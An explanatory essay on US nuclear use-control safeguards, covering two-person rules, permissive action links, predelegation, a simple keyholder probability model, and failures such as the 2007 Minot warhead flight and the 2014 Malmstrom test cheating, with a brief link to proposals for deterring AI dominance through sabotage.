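# Two-person rules and permissive action links as brakes on the use of weapons

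## What two-person rules and coded locks are

A two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or its controls, and requires two qualified people for critical steps, each able to detect a wrong act by the other. A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock in or on a nuclear weapon that prevents arming until someone enters the right code. The United States has used both since the early 1960s. Both exist because a nuclear force needs many people close to its weapons to guard, repair, move and, if ordered, fire them, and no government wants any one of those people to be able to set a weapon off.

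### Three dangers

A nuclear weapon can go off wrongly in three ways. The first is an accident, such as a bomber crash or a fire in a storage building. The second is an unauthorized act, in which somebody with access, such as a missile officer or a technician, tries to use a weapon without an order. The third is a mistaken order, in which the president, who has the legal power to order nuclear use, does so for a bad reason, for instance because a warning system has falsely reported an attack.

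The United States built two-person rules and PALs to deal with unauthorized acts. They do little about mistaken orders.

The official standards have the same gap. The Department of Defense directive *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013), which sets policy for the whole field, contains four standards for nuclear weapon systems. Two deal with accidents and with inadvertent arming or launch, and a third deals with physical security. The fourth calls for measures to prevent deliberate arming or launch, except under emergency war orders or at the direction of "competent authority". Under the same directive, the president is the sole authority for nuclear use, so a presidential order falls inside the exception whatever the reasons behind it.

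The U.S. Air Force, which runs the missiles and bombers, makes the same distinction. *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) defines an "unauthorized launch" as a deliberate launch or release before execution of an emergency war order. If a radar fault convinced everyone that an attack was under way and the president ordered a reply, the resulting launch would not be unauthorized under this definition. Air Force designers also treat targeting data that arrives through national command channels as valid on receipt.

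Sigma 14 is a category of secrets about ways to bypass a weapon's protections. As a precaution against well-informed insiders, the Department of Defense does not let people cleared for these secrets serve on a two-person team that could gain access to a weapon.

### The official terms

Use control is the broadest term. The Department of Defense uses it for the measures, including design features, procedures, security and safety rules, that let crews carry out a proper order and "prevent or delay" any nuclear use without one. These two aims are in tension, since whatever slows a thief may also slow a crew with a genuine order. A lock that only delays an intruder for an hour is still useful if guards are on the way. The glossary of the department's directive defines "prevent" as minimizing the chance of an event, which "does not imply absolute assurance".

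The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2020* (2020), an unofficial guide from the Pentagon's nuclear office, gives the fullest public description of the two-person rule. Whenever anyone has authorized access to a nuclear weapon, at least two people must be present. Both must have passed a reliability screening program and know the task well enough to spot an incorrect or unauthorized action. The Air Force calls this the two-person concept, and a space where it applies is a no-lone zone. The rule mostly covers maintenance, storage and the handling of codes, but its best-known use is the pair of launch keys. *Two-man rule*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2018), gives the keys as a physical example of the rule, because the keyholes are too far apart for one person to turn both keys within the short time allowed.

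The Department of Defense's handbook defines a PAL a little more broadly than everyday usage does, as a device in or attached to a nuclear weapon system that blocks arming, launching or both until someone inserts "a prescribed, discrete code or combination". Not every US weapon has one. An older manual chapter, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), uses the term more narrowly. It treats the PAL as a feature of the warhead, and separately lists two other coded systems, the Code Enable System for bombers and submarines and the Positive Enable System for intercontinental missiles, as features of the larger weapon system. The handbook's broader wording makes it easy to call all three PALs.

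The distinction matters most for Minuteman, the American land-based missile. The crew enters an enable code in an underground launch control center, not at the warhead, to make a missile ready to accept a launch command.

A keyholder is a person or office whose approval the law or the machinery requires before anyone can use a weapon. The directive's glossary does not define the term. Under American law, the president is the only keyholder for nuclear weapons. The machinery adds several more, because a missile in a silo cannot launch until officers underground turn their keys.

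### One order, from decision to detonation

Minuteman III is the easiest weapon to follow because the Air Force publishes the missile's safety rules. The United States had 400 of these missiles in 2020.

The sequence may start with a warning from the radars and infrared satellites that watch for launches. The Department of Defense looks for two independent sources that work on different physical principles, so that a fault in one kind of sensor is not mistaken for an attack. The president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff then receive the assessment in an emergency conference. The sequence may also start without a warning, since the United States has never ruled out using nuclear weapons first. In both cases, the president makes the decision. A military aide stays close by with the "football", a case that holds communication tools and a codebook, according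 to Brookings (2020), a Washington research institute. It reportedly also holds a book of prepared strike plans. The president can pick one of those or, if time allows, ask Strategic Command, the headquarters for US nuclear forces, to draw up another.

No PAL or two-person rule operates when the president decides whether to order a launch, which is the step at which a mistaken order would originate. Advisers can argue with the president, but the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, describes a system in which the president needs nobody's agreement and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. Officers have a duty to obey only legal orders, but the service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and perhaps a changed order more often than to a refusal. There may be very little time for this. A missile from Russia takes around 30 minutes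 to arrive and one from a nearby submarine perhaps half that, and some analysts think the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide. Critics of prompt launch point to several false warnings of attack during the Cold War. Its defenders reply that the president can always wait, and that nobody would read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack in today's conditions.

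The president must next prove their identity to officers at the Pentagon, using unique codes reportedly kept on a card known as the "biscuit". General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the country's most senior officer, described his role in a 2021 memorandum to Congress, cited by the Congressional Research Service. He would join a conference to authenticate the order and make sure the president was "fully informed" about its implications. He said he was in the chain of communication but not the chain of command, which means the chairman can inform the decision but has no vote on it.

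The order then travels to the crews as an emergency action message, over land lines, satellites and relay aircraft. Physical damage could stop it, so the military keeps many routes open. A forged message could reach the crews and still fail, because they check it. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023), two certified officers are on duty in each launch control center, and both must authenticate an execution order before either starts an enable or launch command. One of them may sleep during a quiet shift, but once the sealed container of authenticators is open, both must be awake and able to detect an unauthorized act by the other. According to the National Park Service, which preserves a retired Minuteman site, the officers in that system then unlocked a small red safe, took out two keys, and read the coded countdown back to each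 other letter by letter.

The two officers check whether the order is genuine. The published rules include no step for judging whether the attack warning behind the order was true, and the officers would have no way to find out.

The crew then enables the missile. Until an authenticated order arrives, the enable switch and the launch switch both stay in a safe setting. Someone who had seized a launch center without the codes could not get past this step. To guard against insiders, the U.S. Air Force forbids any individual, courier team or installation team to hold a combination of codes and coding devices that would reveal what it takes to enable or launch a weapon. In normal operation, crews in at least two launch centers monitor every missile in a squadron and can send it an inhibit command. A crew that sees signs of an unauthorized enable or launch command must start sending that inhibit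 command at once.

Launching a missile normally takes four officers, two in each of two places. A key turn by each pair sends what the missile force calls a launch vote, and a photo caption in the Twentieth Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability* explains that two different votes enable a launch. The U.S. Air Force's safety rules also provide for a "one-vote timer" with a minimum setting of 30 minutes, which gives the other launch centers time to notice and inhibit a single launch command. Such a timer makes sense only if one vote can launch the missile when nobody inhibits the command before time runs out. Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the missile force, therefore seems to overstate slightly when it describes a launch as impossible without a second launch center to confirm it. The timer is probably meant to let a lone surviving center carry out an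 order in wartime. In peacetime, it means that stopping a rogue crew depends on colleagues at other centers noticing the command and inhibiting it in time.

No one can recall a missile after launch. In the U.S. Air Force's terms, a person can withdraw "human intent" only up to the final irreversible action, which is the launch or release of the weapon. Commanders can, however, recall a bomber until it drops or fires a weapon.

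The last step happens inside the warhead. A barrier keeps stray electrical energy away from the parts that cause detonation, and the only ways through it are switches called stronglinks. According to the Department of Defense's handbook, modern safety requirements call for two independent stronglinks. The first opens on a unique pattern of pulses that signals human intent. The weapon cannot store this pattern, so a person has to supply it. The second opens on a pattern that corresponds to the right flight path, which a device that senses the trajectory often supplies. A wrong pattern makes the switch lock up. Other parts, called weaklinks, are designed to fail early. In the handbook's example of a fuel fire, a weaklink fails at 450°F, leaving the weapon unable to fire before the stronglink fails at 1,100°F.

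These are mainly defenses against accidents. In normal conditions, the Pentagon requires that the chance of a premature nuclear detonation before the enabling and arming signals arrive be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's life. For each credible accident, the limit is one in a million before the enabling signals arrive. Sensors that must detect the acceleration of a real flight also hinder someone who steals a warhead without its missile. They can't stop a launch ordered by mistake, because a missile fired in error accelerates like any other.

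### Codes that identify and codes that unlock

The use of nuclear weapons involves two kinds of code with different functions. Popular accounts often describe the president as carrying "the nuclear codes", as if the card or the football could fire a missile.

An authentication code proves that an order is genuine. The biscuit lets the Pentagon confirm that the caller is the president, and the sealed authenticators let launch crews confirm that the message is real. People then believe the order and act on it, but the code changes nothing in the weapon itself. An unlocking code acts on the hardware. A PAL code allows a warhead to arm, and an enable code lets a Minuteman accept a launch command. The equipment responds to the correct code regardless of who sent it.

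The two kinds of code therefore fail differently. A thief with the president's card would still have to persuade officers at the Pentagon that he was the president, and they would still have to send the order. If he had a PAL code and the weapon it fits, he would not have to persuade anyone, though he would still face the warhead's other safeguards. The codes are also managed differently. MilitarySpot, a military news site, describes a yearly operation across all nine Minuteman squadrons to maintain launch, enable and encryption materials that come from the National Security Agency. Crews do this work between launch centers and silos, and it does not involve the president's card.

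Some of the confusion comes from the government's own terminology. The Department of Defense's handbook uses "authorization code" both for what a submarine or bomber crew receives from outside in order to launch missiles or use bombs and for the digits that a technician enters into a PAL. The emergency action message adds to the confusion because it can contain both an unlocking code and the order that the crew must authenticate.

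### Why the devices come up for cyber weapons and data centers

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state might use a military strike on the data center or a cyber sabotage tool, which is software that disrupts, corrupts or destroys a target's computers or the equipment they run. If a state keeps such tools and strike plans ready, code could spread by accident, an operator could act without orders, or a leader could act on bad intelligence. People who guard nuclear weapons have decades of practice with the first two dangers, so their locks and paired keys are a natural place to look for a model. For a data center, though, a mistaken order is probably the biggest worry. Analysts could misjudge how far a rival's project has got,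 the head of government could believe them, and every officer down the line could correctly confirm that the order is real.

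## Weapons that must always work and never be misused

Any lock or second keyholder that can stop a wrongful launch can also stop a proper one. The code may not reach the crew, the mechanism may jam, or the second officer may be dead. Governments want a nuclear weapon always to work when someone with authority orders its use and never to work otherwise. Measures that serve one of these demands tend to weaken the other, a conflict known as the always/never dilemma. Minuteman's one-vote timer, which delays a lone launch center without disabling it, looks like a compromise between the two demands.

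Other scholars usually credit the phrase to Peter Feaver, a political scientist who studies civilian control of the military. Scott Sagan, who has written on nuclear accidents, credits him in a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* and adds that military commands were "asked to do the impossible". Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which developed PALs, had worked on the problem for decades, and the laboratory's documentary *Always/Never* covers that work. The journalist Eric Schlosser brought the dilemma to a wider public in his 2013 book *Command and Control*, where it is a central theme, according to Newsday's *Eric Schlosser's Command and Control tracks nuclear mishaps*.

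One story in the Sandia film shows how weak the safeguards against misuse once were. In late 1960, a senior scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory met an American soldier in West Germany who was guarding nuclear bombs on German fighter-bombers. The scientist advised him to shoot at the bombs if he ever feared that someone was about to misuse them (Burr, 2014, *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*).

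### The Joint Chiefs' objection

In March 1961 a Defense Department official named Stern proposed an "interlock" that would keep a warhead inert until someone with the key released it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, saw no need for one. They assumed that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness", and they said the weapons in Europe were adequately safe within the limits of operational requirements.

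John Pender, a State Department lawyer, criticized their paper that July in the department's top secret memorandum *Atomic Stockpiles* (1961). He thought its premise begged the question and posed a false issue. Stern's paper had raised the case of a local commander who knows that his communications are poor, believes he is under attack and fires before anyone can tell him not to. A remote electronic interlock would prevent that. Pender thought it might also help with the opposite failure, in which a unit waits for orders until the enemy destroys it. If the launch officer could see his warhead being armed remotely, he could take that as his final alert or even as his order to fire. But Stern thought such a device was still some years away, and the mechanical version then feasible would have done little for either problem.

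Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, gave the Chiefs a better answer a year later. His memorandum is part of the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), which records Kennedy's decision to fit locks to the weapons in NATO commands. Wiesner accepted that a locked weapon would be useless if the number to unlock it never arrived. But he pointed out that the number could be sent wherever a "go code" could, and that any real control over the weapons presumably required a go code already. If necessary, headquarters could release the numbers to American custodians in the field and restore the old state of readiness.

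If Wiesner was right, a lock only slightly reduces the readiness of a unit that would wait for an order anyway. The risk is that staff send the wrong number or lose track of which number fits which weapon, and Wiesner conceded that managing the codes could become "very complex". A lock reduces readiness much more in a unit that expects to fire without an order. Pender suspected that many units did. The general tenor of the Chiefs' paper suggested to him that commanders under attack would use their weapons almost automatically, without waiting for the president, which he found disconcerting.

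He also objected to the Chiefs' assumption that striking the balance was mainly a military matter. He wanted the military to say what readiness required, other departments to judge the drawbacks in their own fields, and the president to settle disagreements. Feaver and Geers (2017) later made a similar but broader point in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, describing a "trilemma" in which strict civilian control is a third demand alongside "always" and "never".

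### Tight and loose control

Feaver calls control assertive when political leaders keep both the decision and the physical means of using the weapons at the center, and delegative when commanders in the field hold the weapons and can act on their own. Assertive control makes misuse less likely, but it may leave the whole force idle if an enemy destroys the capital. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, contrasts the two by what happens when a force loses contact with the center. An assertive force "fails safe", meaning that nobody can fire, while a delegative force "fails deadly", because the people holding the weapons can still use them.

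A government has strong reason to delegate control of its nuclear weapons if it fears decapitation, an attack that kills its leaders or cuts them off. Short warning of an attack is another strong reason, especially for a country with few weapons and an enemy close by. A government that plans to use nuclear weapons early, to stop an invading army, also has reason to give its officers usable weapons before the fighting reaches them. A government that intends to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate can keep control for longer, provided its communications would survive.

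Trust in the armed forces matters too. A government that fears a coup or a mutiny has good reason to keep weapons under central control, and often in pieces. Apartheid South Africa kept its six bombs disassembled, and assembling one required political, military and scientific representatives to act together. A British missile submarine, by contrast, carries everything its crew needs to launch, and a safe aboard holds a letter from the prime minister with instructions for the commander if contact with the government is lost. British officers resisted coded locks for decades. These arrangements did not change when the collapse of the Soviet Union greatly reduced the threat to Britain, which suggests that military tradition and trust explain them at least as well as fear of attack does.

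Narang thinks the two categories are too static. Every state delegates at some point, because somebody in uniform must eventually be able to fire the weapon, and the useful question is when. Some states delegate in peacetime, as the United States did with its Cold War submarines and airborne bombers. Others wait until a crisis, as he expects Pakistan and perhaps India to do, or until deep into a war. By "delegate" he means handing over the physical ability to use a weapon, with or without permission to use it. A state can hand over both, as the British letter shows.

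### Eisenhower's advance permission

Predelegation is advance permission for subordinates to use weapons in stated circumstances. President Eisenhower first approved it for air defense on April 18, 1956, according to *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, a White House staff paper. In May 1957 he signed a broader authorization, which applied when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president. Detailed instructions for commanders took until late 1959.

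The drafting took so long partly because Eisenhower kept tightening the text. The records in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) show him worrying that an officer might assume the authority through "accident or misinformation". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. The permission lasted only until a commander could reach the president or a lawful successor. The National Security Archive, which obtained many of the papers, notes that commanders could not pass the permission further down without specific presidential approval. Even so, it covered a broad range of circumstances, including a major assault on large American forces abroad, and the text mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional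 attacks. If Soviet-bloc armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks alone, the American commander in Europe could have replied with nuclear weapons.

By 1964 the instructions covered four emergencies, which McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, described for President Johnson in *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (Bundy, 1964). In the two defensive cases, commanders could shoot down an air or space attack on the United States, or strike vessels about to launch missiles at it, without calling the president if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack. The other two were retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States and a reply to a major assault on American forces at sea or abroad. In both, commanders had to make every effort to reach the president, although a commander under assault did not have to sacrifice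 his command to do it. In reply to an assault on forces abroad, he could hit the attacking forces but not the Soviet Union.

Johnson had denied during that year's election campaign that any such authority existed. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson never corrected the record.

Feaver and Geers present the case for predelegation fairly. An enemy can't disable the force by killing the president, and the order remains lawful because the president gave it beforehand. Predelegation also costs almost nothing compared with communications built to survive a nuclear war. Their main objection is that it can't work if a lock can stop the commander. He needs everything required to issue a valid order, which means he could also make an unauthorized use look authorized to everyone below him. Locks could still restrain his subordinates, but nothing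 except his own integrity would keep him from misusing the weapons.

Eisenhower had great confidence in his senior officers, but General Curtis LeMay, who ran Strategic Air Command for most of the 1950s, told a presidential commission in 1957 that he would destroy Soviet bombers on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack. None of the four emergencies in Bundy's summary would have allowed that. Up to seven senior commanders held advance authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. The government reportedly planned to revoke some or all of this authority in 1976, but sources told the Los Angeles Times in 1998 that parts of it survived, according to *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. Whether any commanders hold such authority today is secret.

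### What an extra key costs

Requiring more keyholders to approve an order makes misuse less likely but failure more likely. Suppose each keyholder wrongly approves an improper request with probability p, and wrongly blocks a proper order or is unreachable when it comes with probability q. If all k keyholders must approve and their errors are independent, an improper request succeeds with probability p^k, because every keyholder has to err. A proper order fails with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k, because a single missing approval stops it.

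Under a k-of-n rule, any k of the n keyholders can authorize use. With two of three, an improper request succeeds if two or all three keyholders err, which has probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. A proper order fails only if at least two keyholders are missing, so the same formula applies with q in place of p. The table sets both p and q at 0.1.

| Approvals needed | Improper request succeeds | Proper order fails |
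|---|---:|---:|
| One keyholder, acting alone | 10% | 10% |
| Either one of two | 19% | 1% |
| Two of two | 1% | 19% |
| Three of three | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Requiring a second key reduces wrongful use by nine percentage points and increases wrongful failure by nine points. Requiring a third reduces wrongful use by only another 0.9 points and increases wrongful failure by another 8.1, so it is worthwhile only if the expected harm from improper requests, counting how often they arise, is at least nine times the expected harm from proper orders that fail.

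Requiring any two of three keyholders makes both misuse and failure less likely than relying on one. In this simple model the Joint Chiefs' premise is therefore wrong, since a two-person rule with a spare keyholder can increase both safety and readiness. Compared with requiring two of two, adding the spare raises the chance of misuse by 1.8 percentage points and lowers the chance of failure by 16.2.

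The 10% figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. None of the percentages is a yearly risk of nuclear war, because p is the chance of a wrong approval once someone has made an improper request. The formulas assume that all keyholders are equally reliable and that their errors are independent. If a false report fooled all of them, the extra keys would be useless. The value of q also changes in war. If an attack left each keyholder with an even chance of being reachable, a two-of-two rule would fail 75% of the time and a two-of-three rule would fail 50% of the time, the same as with a single keyholder.

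### Retaliation and moves that can wait

How much failure a government should accept depends on what it loses if an order does not go through at once. A country replying to a nuclear attack may have only minutes, its leaders may be dead, and it may get no second chance. An enemy who expects the reply to fail also has more reason to attack. These are the best reasons for putting "always" first, and for spare keyholders or predelegation.

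When a first move can wait, the rule fails much less often because staff have time to try again. Suppose the whole 10% in q comes from people who do not answer the telephone, and staff can call them again the next day with the same odds. Each person's chance of being missed falls to 1%, and two of two then fails only about 2% of the time. Wrongful use hardly rises, as long as a refusal stands and only the people who did not answer get a second call. If staff could also call back people who had refused, each keyholder's chance of wrongly approving would rise from 10% to 19%, and two of two would let through 3.6% of improper requests instead of 1%.

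The potential damage matters as well as the time available. Commanders had the most freedom over targets in the air or at sea, where delay was most dangerous and few civilians were nearby. Eisenhower thought the decision was "a very much less serious matter" when the weapons would hit only military forces. That may have been optimistic, since nobody knew whether the Soviet Union would keep a nuclear war limited. For retaliation against the Soviet Union, where the damage would have been enormous, the instructions still required every effort to reach the president. A planned first strike on another country's territory would combine damage on that scale with time to consult, so "never" should carry much more weight.

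Officials will sometimes insist that a first move can't wait. LeMay would have said this about attacking massing Soviet bombers, because they would soon be in the air. But the urgency depended on his reading of the intelligence. If the Soviet air force had only been holding an exercise, the strike would have started a war that waiting would have avoided.

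## How the two-person rule works and how it has been broken

Extra keys add protection only if each keyholder really checks. The Air Force tries to ensure this with detailed rules on who may work near a nuclear weapon, what they must know and when a person counts as being alone. Even so, crews have slept on duty without permission, skipped checks and swapped test answers, sometimes for years before anyone acted.

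### What the rule requires

The two-person rule requires each member of a team to know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. A missile mechanic and a cook can't form a team, even if both are trustworthy, because the cook would not know if the mechanic connected the wrong cable. Under the U.S. Air Force's general instruction on nuclear surety, each member must also be assigned to the task and trained in nuclear surety. The training, which everyone repeats every 15 months, includes a closed-book test with a pass mark of 80%.

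A team member who sees a wrong act must stop it at once and report it. A lone person in a no-lone zone violates the rule if he has enough time and is close enough to tamper with a weapon, even if he never touches it. Team members may briefly lose sight of someone if this gives nobody a chance to tamper. In a group of three, for instance, one may go to the lavatory, provided he can't reach anything sensitive from there. Crews may depart from the rule in an emergency that threatens people or the weapon, but war exercises do not count as emergencies. Under the U.S. Air Force's missile rules, no emergency permits the use of a weapon without an authenticated order.

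Because two people can also conspire, the Air Force keeps the full set of codes from any one team. It also divides the launch function of some equipment among separate components, so that no team has access to all of them. Two-person teams fix numbered seals to the equipment in launch centers and inspect the seals at every crew change, so tampering should leave a trace.

### Choosing the two

Commanders use the Personnel Reliability Program to decide who may serve on these teams. Candidates must be US citizens with a security clearance, and investigators reinvestigate them every five years, according to the criteria quoted in The President and the Bomb's *DOD Instruction 5210.42*.

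Much of the screening happens after someone has the job. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) requires a certifying official, normally the unit's commander, to observe members often enough to judge their behavior. Members agree to let officials see their medical, police, employment and credit records. Those in uniform take a drug test every year. If a doctor prescribes a sedating drug that could impair a member's decisions, the commander must be told immediately.

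Members must also report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability. Officially, losing certification is not a punishment, which should make people more willing to report problems. But officers can't do the job without certification, so they still have a reason to keep quiet about a friend's drinking or their own depression. This kind of screening is much more likely to detect addiction, debt or mental illness than boredom, which seems to have played a larger part in the known failures.

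### Two officers, and then two more

Bruce Blair, who later became a leading critic of American nuclear command, was a Minuteman launch officer in Montana in October 1973. In the National Park Service's *Bruce Blair*, he recalls receiving an order just before midnight to raise the alert level, because Washington wanted to warn the Soviet Union to stay out of the Arab-Israeli war. After he decoded the order and found it valid, he and his crewmate opened the safe and took out the launch keys and the codes for authenticating a launch order. They strapped into their chairs in case a nuclear explosion shook the underground capsule, but no launch order came.

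The safe holding the launch keys has two locks, one for each officer, so neither can take out the keys alone. After authenticating the order and enabling the missiles, the officers turn the keys together. (The widely spaced keyholes in Wellerstein's example belonged to the Titan II, an older missile.) Blair put the whole sequence, from receiving the order to firing, at 60 seconds. That might be long enough for a second officer to notice a wrong code or a missed step, but hardly long enough to consider whether the order made sense.

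Blair's crew had ten missiles of its own and backup responsibility for another 40. A squadron had five such crews, so if one pair went rogue without a second launch vote, the other four crews would be ready to inhibit its launch command.

The U.S. Air Force has also planned for the loss of those other crews. If only one center can still monitor and inhibit a squadron's missiles, its crew must clear the launch codes from its equipment and may keep only the inhibit code in its launch panel, so it can stop a launch but not start one. The alternative is to send people to the silos to lock the safety switches by hand. In a serious crisis, headquarters can let a lone center keep its launch codes. Two full crews should then share the capsule as soon as the situation permits, and both must authenticate any order, which preserves the requirement for four officers.

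On a bomber, the rule has to work inside one aircraft, because there is no counterpart to the second launch center. In the B-2, the pilot and the mission commander each have a consent panel with switches to unlock and prearm the weapons, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for U.S. Strategic Bomber Aircraft* (2024). All these switches stay off, under a cover with safety wire and a seal, until the crew has authority to prepare the weapons for release. The B-52 also divides its controls between two panels and adds a coded switch. A bomber's hours in flight also leave time to recall it.

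An American missile submarine relies more on the number of people needed for a launch. Many crew members at different stations must take part, and they need a code from outside, so a plot would require far more than two people. But a submarine on patrol is alone and hidden, and no other crew can block its launch.

### Sleeping officers and open doors

Blair (2015), who had served on a Minuteman crew, wrote that crews broke the rule in the missile's early years by sleeping on duty and that the Air Force deliberately ignored it. He cites no official finding on how common this was. In 1977 the Air Force installed a new lock on the launch panel so that it could let one officer nap. Since then, it has allowed one officer to sit awake and alone at the controls while the other sleeps, which partly waives the rule.

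Crews have also ignored the conditions under which they are allowed to sleep. Both officers must be awake if the blast door is open or if anyone else is in the capsule, with narrow exceptions for senior commanders. In 2013 the Air Force punished four officers over two breaches of the door rule, according to CBS News' *4 Air Force officers punished for breaking nukes rules*. At Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota that April, one officer opened the door to a cook delivering meals while his crewmate napped, a spokesman said in Space Daily's *US officers left blast door open at nuclear missile posts*. One of the two admitted breaking the rule "a few" times before. In May, a maintenance worker at Malmstrom in Montana found a crew's deputy commander asleep with the door open and reported it. The deputy first denied it, then confessed and said her crew commander had encouraged her to lie.

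If her account is accurate, the person responsible for detecting and reporting a violation had asked their partner to hide one. Lieutenant General James Kowalski, who ran Global Strike Command, blamed poor discipline rather than training. The command knew of no other disciplinary cases over blast doors in at least two years, but officials told the Associated Press that crews had broken the blast door rules more often without getting caught.

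The immediate danger was probably small. An intruder would first have had to pass armed patrols, cameras and a guarded elevator, and since 1977 the code to enable the missiles has come only with a launch order. Blair also worried that the lapse could let an intruder compromise other codes. The Pentagon might then have to cancel them, leaving the president unable to launch much of the force until new ones arrived.

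### Six warheads that nobody missed

On August 30, 2007, a B-52 carried six nuclear warheads from Minot to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana without its crew knowing. The Air Force was moving cruise missiles between the bases after removing their warheads. Each flight could carry twelve missiles, six on a pylon under each wing.

The *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, traces the mistake to a change of plan. Staff at Minot decided to replace one of the two pylons with another whose missiles had parts closer to expiry. They corrected the movement plan but not the work documents that crews used every day, which still listed the original pylon. Nobody had taken the warheads out of that pylon's missiles.

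Four groups should have caught this. The crew that opened the storage building had to verify every weapon inside before doing anything else, which takes about 45 minutes. To save time, crews at Minot routinely hitched up the trailer during the check, and this time the check itself was inadequate. The convoy crew, the aircraft's crew chief and the bomber crew then failed to do their own checks properly. An officer from the bomber crew inspected only one of the two pylons, the harmless one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*.

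The bomber then sat on the ramp at Barksdale for nine hours, until a convoy crew followed the procedure and found the warheads. Senator Carl Levin said at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, published as *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), that the warheads had been missing for more than 36 hours before anyone noticed.

Several crews handled the missiles at Minot, but they ignored the checks that would have made a second person useful. The two-person rule effectively stopped applying once the warheads had left the storage area, because nobody sets up a no-lone zone around missiles they believe to be empty. An Air Force general assured the senators that the weapons were "always in the hands of America's airmen", which was true, but the airmen did not know that the missiles carried warheads.

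All four checks failed at Minot because crews believed the missiles were inert and nothing in the paperwork suggested otherwise. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several supposedly separate checks at once. If each check missed a live warhead one time in ten and the errors were independent, all four would miss it once in 10,000 times. Better markings might have prevented the mistake. Crews had once put placards on several sides of a harmless pylon and orange cones around it, but by 2007 the practice at Minot had dwindled to a sheet of paper somewhere on the pylon.

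The Air Force's investigators blamed a small group of airmen at the two bases. The Defense Science Board panel found a wider problem when its members questioned other crews. There was considerable confusion about the procedure, and some people did not think "verify" meant physically looking. Seven leaders lost their posts, and 90 people temporarily lost their certification for nuclear duties. The Air Force also stopped storing nuclear and non-nuclear weapons together and required placards on all the non-nuclear ones, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

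### The Malmstrom tests

In January 2014 the Air Force announced that 34 launch officers at Malmstrom were involved in cheating on a proficiency test. It was the largest known case in the missile force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014). Investigators eventually looked at 100 officers and could not substantiate the allegations against nine, according to the magazine's *Malmstrom Cheating Investigation Wraps Up*. The other 91, nearly half of the roughly 190 launch officers at the base, faced anything from a letter of counseling to a court-martial.

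Nobody was alone with a weapon in this case, and crews could still follow the two-person rule fully. But the rule depends on each officer knowing the job well enough to catch the other's mistakes, and the tests no longer showed which officers did. Most probably knew enough. When the Air Force retested the whole missile force, 97 of the first 100 officers to finish passed, according to Air Force Global Strike Command, although by then they had strong reason to study.

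Their colleagues' silence is more worrying. So many people were involved that a large share of the base's launch officers must have known, and reliability screening depends on colleagues reporting one another. The official investigation concluded that the cheating might never have come out without a separate drug inquiry that led to two Malmstrom officers, according to Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke Test Cheating Linked to Flawed Leadership*. The officers followed the two-person rule in form but ignored the duty to report that supports it.

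The habit may have started before they reached the base. According to the Observer-Reporter, investigators found evidence that instructors at the missile school in California had "conditioned" trainees to expect help on tests.

### Fifteen hundred Dull Swords

"Dull Sword" is the Air Force's label for less serious incidents involving nuclear weapons. Blair cites a list, obtained through a freedom of information request, that shows nearly 1,500 such incidents from 2009 to 2013, or about 300 a year. They range from broken handling equipment to security lapses and violations of safety rules, some of them intentional.

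The total is a poor measure of how well the two-person rule works. In the intentional violations, somebody ignored a rule, though not necessarily this one. When equipment broke, two people may have followed the rule perfectly and reported the fault. A unit that reports every small problem will have a longer list than one that hides them. The list does show that small departures from normal were routine in these years, after the reforms that followed Minot.

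### Why the checks wear away

At Minot each shortcut saved time and did no visible harm. The Defense Science Board found that crews had changed their procedures without proper review by anyone above the wing, the unit that runs the base's bombers. Bomber units had also stopped recording serial numbers and signing for weapons each time a weapon changed hands, while the missile force still did both for its warheads. The bomber units dropped these steps where the work was most repetitive and felt least like handling weapons for war. The Air Force said the two forces differed because missile warheads routinely leave the base, whereas bomber weapons moved only within it, for exercises.

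Inspectors should have noticed, but inspections had become perfunctory too, and some required a unit to prepare only one aircraft. General Larry Welch, who led the panel, told senators that their scope had become "too thin" to demonstrate readiness, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*.

A good report on the missile force may reveal little about how its crews behave. In 2008 Welch's panel judged that the force had remained tightly focused on its mission. Five years later, MPR News' *US nuclear force faces a cascade of missteps* (2013) reported that crews were leaving blast doors open and that commanders at Minot had taken 17 launch officers off duty amid what one officer called "rot". The cheating scandal followed within months. It seems more likely that the panel missed existing habits than that standards collapsed quickly, because the Malmstrom investigation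 found that the officers had probably picked up standards that predated their current commanders' tenure. But commanders change often, so this doesn't prove that the habits went back to 2008.

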